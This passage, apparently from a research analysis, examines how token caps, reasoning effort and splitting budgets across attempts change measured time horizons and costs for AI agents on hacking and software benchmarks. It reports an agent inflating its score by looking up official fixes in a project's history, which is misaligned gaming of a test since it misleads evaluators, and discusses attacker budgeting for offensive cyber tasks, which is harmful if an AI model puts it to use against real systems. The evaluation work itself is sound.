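METR introduced the method for software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, human experts attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

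$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that a human completes in time $t$. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model, and a higher $\beta$ means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 50% or 80% and solving for $t$ gives the horizon.

If $\beta$ is 0.69, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with even odds on 4-hour tasks then has 4-to-1 odds on 1-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1 hour.

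A horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they solve. An agent's chance of solving a particular task at its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

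AISI applies the method to its CTFs, usually with an 80% success threshold. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. AISI reports the budget with its results. For example, it says that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

### Why a cap cuts off long tasks first

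A hypothetical agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and it always succeeds if it has enough tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it solves every task up to 2.5 hours and none longer. With a cap of 50 million, it solves every task up to 50 hours. The logistic fit treats a run that reached the cap the same as one that failed for lack of skill, so the same agent gets two very different time horizons.

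AISI measured how the fewest tokens any real agent needed for a task rose with the time the task takes a human. It used 78 of its own CTFs, with results from 11 models, and 211 of METR's software tasks, with results from 20. The token count was roughly proportional to human time raised to an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

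AISI's round figures for the same relationship rise much faster than the fitted exponents predict. The table compares the two, with predictions that assume a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens and a week is 40 working hours.

| Human time | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 | AISI's round figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 57,000 | 17,000 | Thousands |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million | Millions |
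| 1 working week | 13 million | 40 million | Billions |

A working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1.0 implies 2,400 times as many tokens. Going from thousands to billions of tokens is about a millionfold increase, which would require an exponent of nearly 1.8. Even a narrow reading of that range, from 9,000 tokens to 1 billion, requires an exponent of about 1.5.

The round figures might describe typical use rather than the fewest tokens needed for a success. In MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs. One model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that AISI says would take an engineer weeks. The cyber results are closer to the fitted exponents. On The Last Ones, the minimum of 30 million tokens is 1.5 million per hour of expert time. But Mythos Preview's successes on AISI's longest CTFs took at most 2.5 million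 tokens each, so even "millions for an hour" can be too high for a recent model.

The fitted exponent is uncertain too. The fit takes, for each task, the successful run with the fewest tokens, so it leaves out long tasks that no agent could solve within the token cap. This makes the exponent look smaller. But many agents solve the short tasks, which raises the chance that one succeeds with unusually few tokens and makes the exponent look larger.

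### What a larger budget did to measured horizons

AISI estimated time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens by applying those caps retrospectively. The table gives these estimates and a separate one for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Model | Success rate | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Increase in budget | Increase in horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | 80% | 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | 4 hours at 50 million | 20-fold | 6-fold | AISI |
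| Current frontier | 80% | 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | 14 hours at 50 million | 20-fold | 7-fold | AISI |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 5-fold | 3.4-fold | The Decoder |

If tokens were the only obstacle, a 20-fold increase in budget would lengthen the horizon 20-fold with an exponent of 1.0 and 72-fold with an exponent of 0.7. The measured increase was only six- or sevenfold, so some of the failures at 2.5 million tokens must have had other causes, such as a lack of skill. An 80% horizon also requires enough tokens for most runs to finish, and the typical run may need far more than the run that uses the fewest.

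The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 4-hour one because AISI's longest CTF takes an expert only 12 hours. The 14-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve past that point, which assumes that success keeps falling at the same rate.

Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks and found that task difficulty hardly increased as human completion time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If CTFs have a similar range where difficulty barely rises, a small improvement could multiply a weak model's horizon several times. The rise AISI reported, from 40 minutes to 4 hours, is above the range found in METR's tasks.

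### How the budget changes the measured pace

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of frontier models, measured with 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been 8 months. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

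Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens made measured progress look faster because newer models gained more than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the increase had multiplied every model's time horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would have stayed the same.

If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, a 60% steeper trend would double it about every 2.9 months. It would then grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. If the larger budget raised the newest models' horizons sevenfold, it would have raised those of models a year older only about 2.4-fold. These figures are illustrative, since the 4.7 months and the 60% come from different sets of models. The steeper trend also depends on the newest models' horizons at 50 million tokens, which are the hardest to estimate.

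Errors in human times matter less for the pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's software results with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount, so the doubling time stays the same. The budget can change the doubling time because it affects some models' horizons more than others.

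### Is there a good reason to keep the low cap?

AISI says it keeps the 2.5-million-token cap so that horizons remain measurable and comparable. It wrote in May 2026 that success rates without the cap are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate.

If a model solves every task, its time horizon has no finite estimate, because shifting the fitted logistic curve towards longer tasks always improves the fit. If the model fails only a few tasks, the estimate is finite but very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated 50% horizon on METR's nearly saturated software tasks was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

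However, AISI later published horizons at 50 million tokens, so "impossible" was too strong. It used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This gives a finite horizon even when failures are rare, but the horizon then depends partly on the penalty. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in a similar penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

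The low cap was also failing at its purpose by May, because Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt under it. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. Six tasks are too few to show how success declines as tasks get longer, and results from models that never fail them give no information about that decline.

These results are hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only about 2 hours at the same budget. The 2 hours may be a point on the fitted trend, which both models had exceeded. Or the models may have failed some shorter tasks, which would lower their horizons because the logistic curve assumes that success falls steadily with task length.

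A fixed cap is still useful for showing which of two models achieves more with the same budget, such as 2.5 million tokens per task. Part of the difference in their horizons may come from efficiency, since a model that uses fewer tokens gets further under the same cap. But the comparison doesn't show what either model could do with 50 million tokens, and two models with equal horizons at 2.5 million could have very different horizons at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range.

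### Other estimates for hacking

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, separately estimated the 50% time horizon using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a horizon of roughly 3 hours with 2 million tokens.

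A model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon, so the 3 hours can't be compared directly with AISI's 80% figures. With the slope assumed earlier, a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 47 minutes. That is close to the 40 minutes AISI found for one recent model at a similar budget, although the real slopes may differ.

The rise in GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours probably overstates the effect of more tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, explains that Lyptus used the larger budget only on tasks the model had failed. Those tasks therefore got a second attempt as well as more tokens, while earlier successes still counted.

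A second attempt can raise a horizon by itself. If a model has a 29% chance of solving a task, two independent attempts give it a 50% chance of at least one success. With the assumed slope, the model has a 29% chance on tasks 2.4 times as long as its 50% horizon, so a retry with the same token limit could raise the horizon up to 2.4-fold. The real effect would be smaller if the model had no chance on some of the tasks. Rerunning every task at 10 million tokens, including those already solved, would separate the effect of the retry from that of the extra tokens.

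An earlier estimate used much smaller budgets. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, tested models on five datasets with one attempt per task and at most 15 tool calls on the easiest CTFs and 25 on the others. At the 2,000 new tokens per turn assumed above, 25 turns would use about 650,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of AISI's low cap.

The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time. Peters suggests this was partly because many of the human times were based on the fastest teams in elite competitions, which makes tasks seem short. Exploits can also fail completely after one wrong step. The cap of 25 tool calls may be another reason, since longer CTFs are more likely to need more than that.

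Peters found a doubling time of about 5 months, close to AISI's 4.7 and Lyptus's 5.7. The agreement suggests that hacking ability at small budgets has been doubling about every five months. All three trends come from tests with low caps, so they provide little evidence about the pace at large budgets.

### Longer tasks instead of a low cap

Testers can also keep horizons measurable by adding tasks long enough that the best models fail them. By May 2026, METR considered measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing software tasks. In November, it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable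 Tasks* (2026).

Human completion times are harder to establish for longer tasks, because few experts can spend weeks on a timed test. Longer tasks also need larger token budgets. At 1 million tokens per human hour, a 40-hour task would take 40 million tokens, so an agent limited to 2.5 million would probably fail it however skilled it was. After each set of runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, which helps to identify such failures before they lower the measured time horizon.

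## Does more thinking before each action help?

The token budgets behind these time horizons cover thinking as well as actions. In most published hacking tests, models succeed more often when they think more before each action. The largest gains are around 15 percentage points, but some models do worse.

### What an effort setting controls

Providers bill for the reasoning a model writes before it acts, though users often can't read it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

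Testers can control how much a model thinks with an effort setting, which is a label such as "low" or "high", or with a thinking allowance, which is the most tokens the model may spend on reasoning in one call. Effort labels don't mean the same thing for every model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of creating effort settings. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in their instructions, whereas training for Kimi K3 penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem. For GLM-5.2, "high" is the lowest setting with any reasoning.

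Neither control sets the total budget of an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 thinking tokens per call on their benchmarks outside cybersecurity, within total budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. A model may also use far less than its allowance. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was allowed 32,000 thinking tokens per request in some sessions and 4,000 in others, but it used a median of about 400 per turn in both.

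Under a fixed total, more thinking per turn leaves fewer turns. How many fewer depends on whether the thinking stays in the history that the model rereads. Suppose, as before, that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history and that there is no compaction. If the model then thinks for an extra 2,000 tokens per turn, the total after $N$ turns is

$$\text{thinking kept: } 2{,}000\,N(N+1)$$
$$\text{thinking dropped: } 1{,}000\,N(N+1)+2{,}000\,N$$

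A budget of 50 million tokens lasts about 223 turns without the extra thinking, 158 if the scaffold keeps the thinking in context, and 222 if the scaffold drops it. Dropped thinking uses little of the budget because it counts only once, but the model may then have to work out the same things again. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the ExploitBench runs use "reasoning continuity", which presumably means the model keeps its earlier thinking.

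Caps on output tokens, money or time leave less room for extra thinking, because all thinking counts as output, takes time to generate and usually costs more per token than rereading a stored history.

### Effort in hacking tests

Wang and colleagues compared four models with and without thinking on 300 of CyberGym's tasks. GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of the flaws with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. The margin of error on that 14-point gain is about 6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. High reasoning also moved GPT-5 from well behind Claude Sonnet 4 to ahead of it.

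The other three models gained modestly. But the two Claude models could use only 2,048 thinking tokens per call, and might have gained more with a higher limit. CyberGym capped turns, so GPT-5's gain might have been smaller under a fixed total of tokens or money.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how effort affects a skill that agents need for finding flaws. The agent receives a real program's source code and must construct an input that makes the program take a particular branch, a path it follows only when some condition holds. In one version of the test, the agent can run a checker that reports how close an input came, while the other version provides no such feedback. GLM-5.1 made one attempt at each of 60 tasks at every setting.

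| Effort | Solved with feedback | Solved without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 60 (25.0%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |
| Medium | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |
| High | 23 of 60 (38.3%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

High effort scored highest in both versions, but the samples are too small to show by how much. With feedback, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from low to high effort runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 30. Without feedback, a gap as large as the one between medium and high would appear by chance about 2% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between low and high about 10% of the time. The differences between low and medium are only two tasks, too small to show which is better.

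With 60 attempts per setting and a starting rate of 25%, a test would reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more. Detecting the 13-point gap measured with feedback would take about 190 attempts per setting. These calculations treat the settings as separate samples, but every setting used the same 60 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise.

Another run gives a rough check on how much scores vary from run to run. In their main comparison, Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 at its default effort, and it solved 14 tasks with feedback and one without. If the default matches low or medium effort, the two runs at that setting differed by at most three tasks. If it matches high, they differed by nine tasks with feedback and ten without, which is more than the difference between any two effort settings.

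*Reveree* (2026) reports mixed results on reverse-engineering CTFs, with one attempt per task. On a set of the New York tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 51.7% at low effort, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra-high. These rates fit 30, 28 and 26 solves out of 58 tasks, so chance could easily explain the decline. GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 24.1% at its baseline setting to 34.5% at its highest, and GPT-5 rose from 36.4% to 43.6%, but both did worse at medium effort than at baseline.

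The $3 spending cap on each attempt may also have hurt Opus 4.7 at higher effort. Across the whole study, Opus 4.7 reached its budget in 85% of its failures. Raising the cap to $5 turned 14% of the failures that had reached the $3 cap in the standard set-up into successes, although some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt at $3.

OpenAI now publishes curves across effort levels for GPT-5.6 instead of single scores. It plots success against output tokens for ExploitGym and for SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in JavaScript engines. Unlike AISI's capability curves, a curve across effort levels can fall, because the agent may behave differently at each level. OpenAI also gives the ExploitGym results under both two-hour and six-hour limits, which helps readers see whether runs with more thinking ran out of time.

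If more thinking doesn't raise scores, the tasks may simply be too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 got full marks on two software tasks at all five effort levels, though on one of them the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.7% on OpenAI's current set of CTFs, so that set also leaves little room for improvement.

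### When to think and when to try

Thinking saves tokens when it prevents enough failed turns. Late in a long run, the model may reread 70,000 tokens of history at every turn, so 10,000 tokens of thinking that prevent one failed turn save seven times as many tokens as they use. At the start, when the history is only 3,000 tokens long, trying an input and reading the error uses fewer tokens than thinking for 10,000. Prompt caching makes the advantage of thinking smaller in money than in tokens.

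Thinking should therefore help most when a failed try wastes a lot of time or compute, or reveals little. For example, an agent may need to trace a condition through several source files, or plan a chain of steps in which an early mistake only shows up much later. Trying is better when the target responds quickly with a useful error, as the web server did in the restaurant task.

SWE-Test partly supports this. With feedback, the number of runs that reached the right function but missed the branch fell from 32 at low effort to 23 at high effort, while the number that never reached the function hardly changed (13 and 14). The extra thinking seems to have helped the agent work out the branch condition rather than find the code. But feedback helped at least as much as effort. Adding feedback at low effort raised the number of solved tasks from 4 to 15, while going from low to high effort without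 feedback raised it from 4 to 11.

Too little thinking can waste turns. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low effort on agent tasks it solved at every setting. Switching reasoning off made the runs 4.6 times as expensive. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a set of tool-use puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of the harder five-task episodes at its lowest effort and 90% at its highest. Its token cost hardly changed, because more reasoning led to fewer failed searches.

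High effort can also make runs longer. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high on software repairs that it completed at every setting. The average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Across the models Sun and colleagues tested, agents at higher effort spent more of their work checking what they had done. An agent may therefore use more turns as well as more tokens per turn, and reach a turn or token limit sooner.

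### Where longer reasoning has hurt

The sharpest drop with more thinking comes from computer use, where agents operate ordinary software. *CLASHarness* (2026) found that raising reasoning effort from low to high improved five of ten models, left four unchanged and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached its 20-step cap in 92% of its failed rounds. A higher cap might have prevented some of those failures, but it would not have stopped the repetition.

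On AI research tasks, in which agents train other language models, the effect of more thinking differed between two versions of the same model family. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Codex-Max did best at medium reasoning effort. High effort used almost twice as many tokens, so the agent had to summarise its history more often, which the researchers believe caused the lower scores. The newer GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort than at medium, despite using 2.8 times as many tokens.

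GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high reasoning effort and 73 at extra-high. At the higher setting, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and in a separate check with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The result is therefore weak evidence that the extra reasoning hurt performance.

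Higher effort can also inflate a score. On a software repair test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Hacking tests could have the same problem if the agent can access solutions to their tasks.

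Testers can vary the effort setting within a task. Sun and colleagues also started each task at the lowest effort and switched to the highest only after a check showed that the agent had failed. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17% less than always using the highest effort. Some of the improvement came from giving failed tasks a second attempt. The method needs a reliable check, such as a CTF flag.

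### Parallel thinking inside one call

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it uses what OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute. Such systems generally produce several lines of reasoning for one prompt, then select or combine them into one reply. The scaffold counts that reply as one turn, however much parallel work went into it.

When a model produces its whole solution in a single call, a nominal pass@1 score can come close to pass@k. A model with a 20% chance of success per try would succeed 83% of the time if it made eight independent tries and could always pick out a correct one. Without a reliable check, the system may choose a wrong answer even when one of the eight is right.

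Parallel thinking works differently for an agent that needs many turns. It improves the choice of each action, while independent attempts repeat the whole run. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right. One ordinary attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 29% of the time. If the agent could instead generate three candidates at every step and always recognise a right one, its chance of completing the task would be

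$$(1-0.2^3)^{10}\approx 0.92$$

Real gains would be much smaller, because the system has to choose an action before seeing its result, and the candidate actions often share the same mistake. But the example shows that a single attempt with parallel thinking can in principle outperform several ordinary attempts.

There is little public evidence on how much scores on hacking tests depend on the amount of thinking before each action. OpenAI did not run GPT-5.5 Pro, the parallel version of GPT-5.5, on its CTFs because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacking web applications, the company says only that both models did slightly better than earlier ones. Outside cybersecurity, the parallel version raised a biochemistry score from 32.3% to 39.3%.

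One run of GPT-5.5 Pro can count as one attempt or several, depending on what the test is for. OpenAI reports pass@1 on CVE-Bench partly because defenders may detect attackers who try many times. For that purpose, the run is one attempt, because the lines of reasoning the model discards never reach the target. But the run may use as much computation as several attempts. A turn cap does not limit this extra computation, and a token cap does so only if the discarded reasoning counts toward it.

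A scaffold can also run work in parallel. In VulnLMP, OpenAI's test on widely used, well-defended software, one campaign can pursue many lines of investigation over several days. Counting such a campaign as a single attempt would greatly understate its compute use. Even with this much compute, neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol independently produced a complete working exploit.

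## Is a fixed budget better spent on one long attempt or many short ones?

A tester or attacker with $B$ tokens can use them all on one attempt, or make $k$ attempts of $B/k$ tokens each. A long attempt can reach solutions that take many turns, while several short ones give the agent more chances to start with a good approach. The better choice depends mainly on how early in an attempt successes tend to come.

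### Cost per success

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes using it alongside the success rate, because a low rate can sound reassuring even when successes are cheap. If 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt costs $1, a success costs about $100.

The cap on each attempt changes this cost. Let $T$ be the number of tokens an attempt would need to succeed, with $T$ infinite if it never would, and let $F(t)$ be the chance of success by $t$ tokens. With a cap of $t$, an attempt uses $T$ tokens if it succeeds and $t$ if it doesn't. If attempts are independent, it takes $1/F(t)$ of them on average to get one success, so the expected cost per success is

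$$C(t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T,t)]}{F(t)}$$

Take an invented "quick" task on which 20% of attempts succeed at 1 million tokens and a further 10% at 10 million. With a cap of 1 million, every attempt costs 1 million and a fifth succeed:

$$C(1\text{M})=\frac{1}{0.2}=5\text{ million tokens}$$

With a cap of 10 million, a fifth of attempts still stop at 1 million, but the rest run to 10 million:

$$C(10\text{M})=\frac{0.2\times 1+0.8\times 10}{0.3}\approx 27\text{ million tokens}$$

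The higher cap raises the success rate per attempt from 20% to 30% but uses more than five times as many tokens per success. On a "slow" task, 30% of attempts succeed at 10 million tokens and none succeed earlier. A cap of 1 million tokens never produces a success on this task, even with unlimited attempts, while a cap of 10 million uses about 33 million tokens per success (10 million / 0.3).

The same contrast appears with a total budget of 10 million tokens. On the quick task, ten short attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success, while one long attempt has a 30% chance. On the slow task, the ten short attempts have no chance of success, and the long attempt still has a 30% chance.

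An agent should restart when a new attempt would take fewer tokens per success than continuing. On the quick task, an attempt that hasn't succeeded after 1 million tokens has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding with another 9 million. That is 72 million tokens per success, compared with 5 million for restarting. On the slow task, the same extra 9 million tokens give a 30% chance, or 30 million tokens per success, which is slightly fewer than restarting would take. If every further million tokens had the same chance of producing a success, restarting would make no difference.

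An attacker often won't know which kind of task they face. One hedge is to make five attempts of 1 million tokens and then switch to attempts of 10 million. On average, this would take about 12 million tokens to succeed on the quick task and 38 million on the slow one, compared with 27 million and 33 million using only long attempts.

When many tasks share one budget, it also helps to move on after a failure, since a failure is evidence that the task is hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) proves that switching to another problem after every attempt solves more distinct problems than staying with each one until it is solved, whatever the mix of difficulties.

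### What failures cost on hacking tasks

Irregular gives figures for a leading model on two of its own challenges. The second required the agent to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Turn cap | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptographic scheme | 100 | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
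| Movement through a network | 1,000 | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Failed attempts, which often run until they reach the cap, used about 99% of the money. On the network challenge, the 1,000-turn cap was probably far too high for an attacker who wanted the lowest cost per success. If every successful attempt cost close to the $7.15 average, a $10 cap would have let them all finish and cut the cost per success to less than $240.

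These costs are very uncertain. A 4.16% success rate is consistent with one success in 24 attempts. If that was the count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. With no successes in $n$ attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$, so the cost per success with the same cap on each attempt is probably at least about a third of the total spent.

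AISI and Irregular each plotted cost per success against the budget per attempt on a set of difficult challenges, AISI in tokens and Irregular in turns. In both cases, cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. With a very low cap, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. With a very high cap, the extra budget mostly prolongs attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. The cost of a run also varies widely between challenges. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged less than $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most others and almost $100 on a few.

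AISI suggests that testers look for the low point of this curve, to estimate capability without using more tokens than necessary. This works for a single task, but on a mixed set the low point can fall at a cap too low for the harder tasks. If a test had equal numbers of the quick and slow tasks above, a 1-million-token cap would use the fewest tokens per success, 10 million compared with 30 million at the higher cap, but it would make the slow half of the test impossible.

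AISI's logarithmic rule leads to the same problem. In the earlier example, where the success rate rises 5.4 points with each doubling of the token cap, a cap of about 3 million tokens uses the fewest tokens per success. But only 8% of attempts succeed at that cap, compared with 30% at 50 million, so a tester who wants to know what the model can do has to set the cap well above 3 million.

### Cybench under a spending cap

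Kassianik and colleagues made three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. The $0.80 row below uses a cap applied after the runs.

| Model | Cap | Success rate | Published cost per solve | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 7 of 117 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 | 0 of 117 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 | 0 of 117 |
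| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 5 of 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | $1.43 | 39 of 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $0.42 | 106 of 117 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | None | 117 of 117 |

The published cost per solve appears to be about three times the cost per success as defined above, because it seems to be the cost of all three attempts divided by the average number of tasks solved in one. If Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 covered only one attempt per task, the average attempt would have cost $2.43, which is above the cap. Counting each successful attempt separately, GPT-5.5's cost per success was about $0.39. DeepSeek v4 Flash's was $0.34 with the lower cap and $0.48 with the higher one.

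In the DeepSeek rows, raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 let failing attempts continue. This added $18.45 in spending and 12 successes, or about $1.54 for each additional success. That is more than four times the average cost per success under the lower cap, but restarting might not have been cheaper, because these attempts were on tasks that were hard for the model. A fresh attempt with a $0.80 cap would have needed roughly a 50% chance of success to match the $1.54 figure.

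In an earlier run, the same increase raised Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4%. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because it had already solved most tasks for less than $0.80.

Refusals make some of these rows misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse, but its refusals lowered its score and cost almost nothing, so it looks like the weakest model apart from Fable 5 and the cheapest per solve. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol scored 87.2% and Terra 85.5%, although Luna, a third GPT-5.6 model, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two sets of runs. Fable 5's zero doesn't measure its skill, since it refused every task before using a tool.

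The researchers also tested defence by having an agent search logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated security incidents. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. They conclude that defensive work depends more on finding the right evidence than on a larger budget.

The comparison is a weak test of that conclusion. Total spending was lower with the higher cap ($39 compared with $44), so the lower cap had rarely limited the attempts. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 attempts. Spending above $0.80 also raised GPT-5.5's score more on the defensive questions (by 6.9 points) than on Cybench. The defensive questions have been public for years, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% on them without seeing any logs, so part of each score probably came from memory.

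### One attempt against ten

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with two, five and ten attempts, keeping the total number of tokens the same, but only on their five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table gives averages over six models at the largest budget, and the total budget at which ten attempts overtook one.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten overtakes one at |
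|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Ten attempts helped most on the two benchmarks where the agent only writes an answer. On the other three, the agent works in an environment that keeps its files and results from turn to turn, and it has to rebuild that progress in each new attempt. Ten attempts overtook one only near the largest budget tested, when each attempt had roughly 0.5 to 3 million tokens.

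The two large gains would also be hard to get in practice, because a real user would have nothing like a CTF flag to show which answer is right.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks. None of these trends is strong evidence by itself, because each comes from only six models, and the trends aren't independent, because the six models are the same each time. The decline is partly because newer models leave fewer tasks unsolved. But that can't explain why three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, or why Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. These models were solving some tasks late in long attempts, and the shorter attempts ended too soon.

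Hacking tasks also have a persistent environment, so they may follow the same pattern. The clearest case is The Last Ones. AISI's agents needed at least 30 million tokens to complete it, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens would all have failed, while one attempt of 100 million sometimes succeeded. Short attempts suit easier tasks and weaker agents. Wei and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 agent on high-school CTFs and found that it stopped improving at 40 turns per attempt, so with a budget of 200 turns it would have done better with ten attempts of 20 turns than with one of 200.

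The best split can also lie between the extremes. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave the Kimi K2.7 model 100 million tokens for a shape-packing problem in which every submission gets a score. Three sessions of equal length produced better solutions than one long session, by 264 Elo points, and than ten short ones, by 355. Those gaps correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

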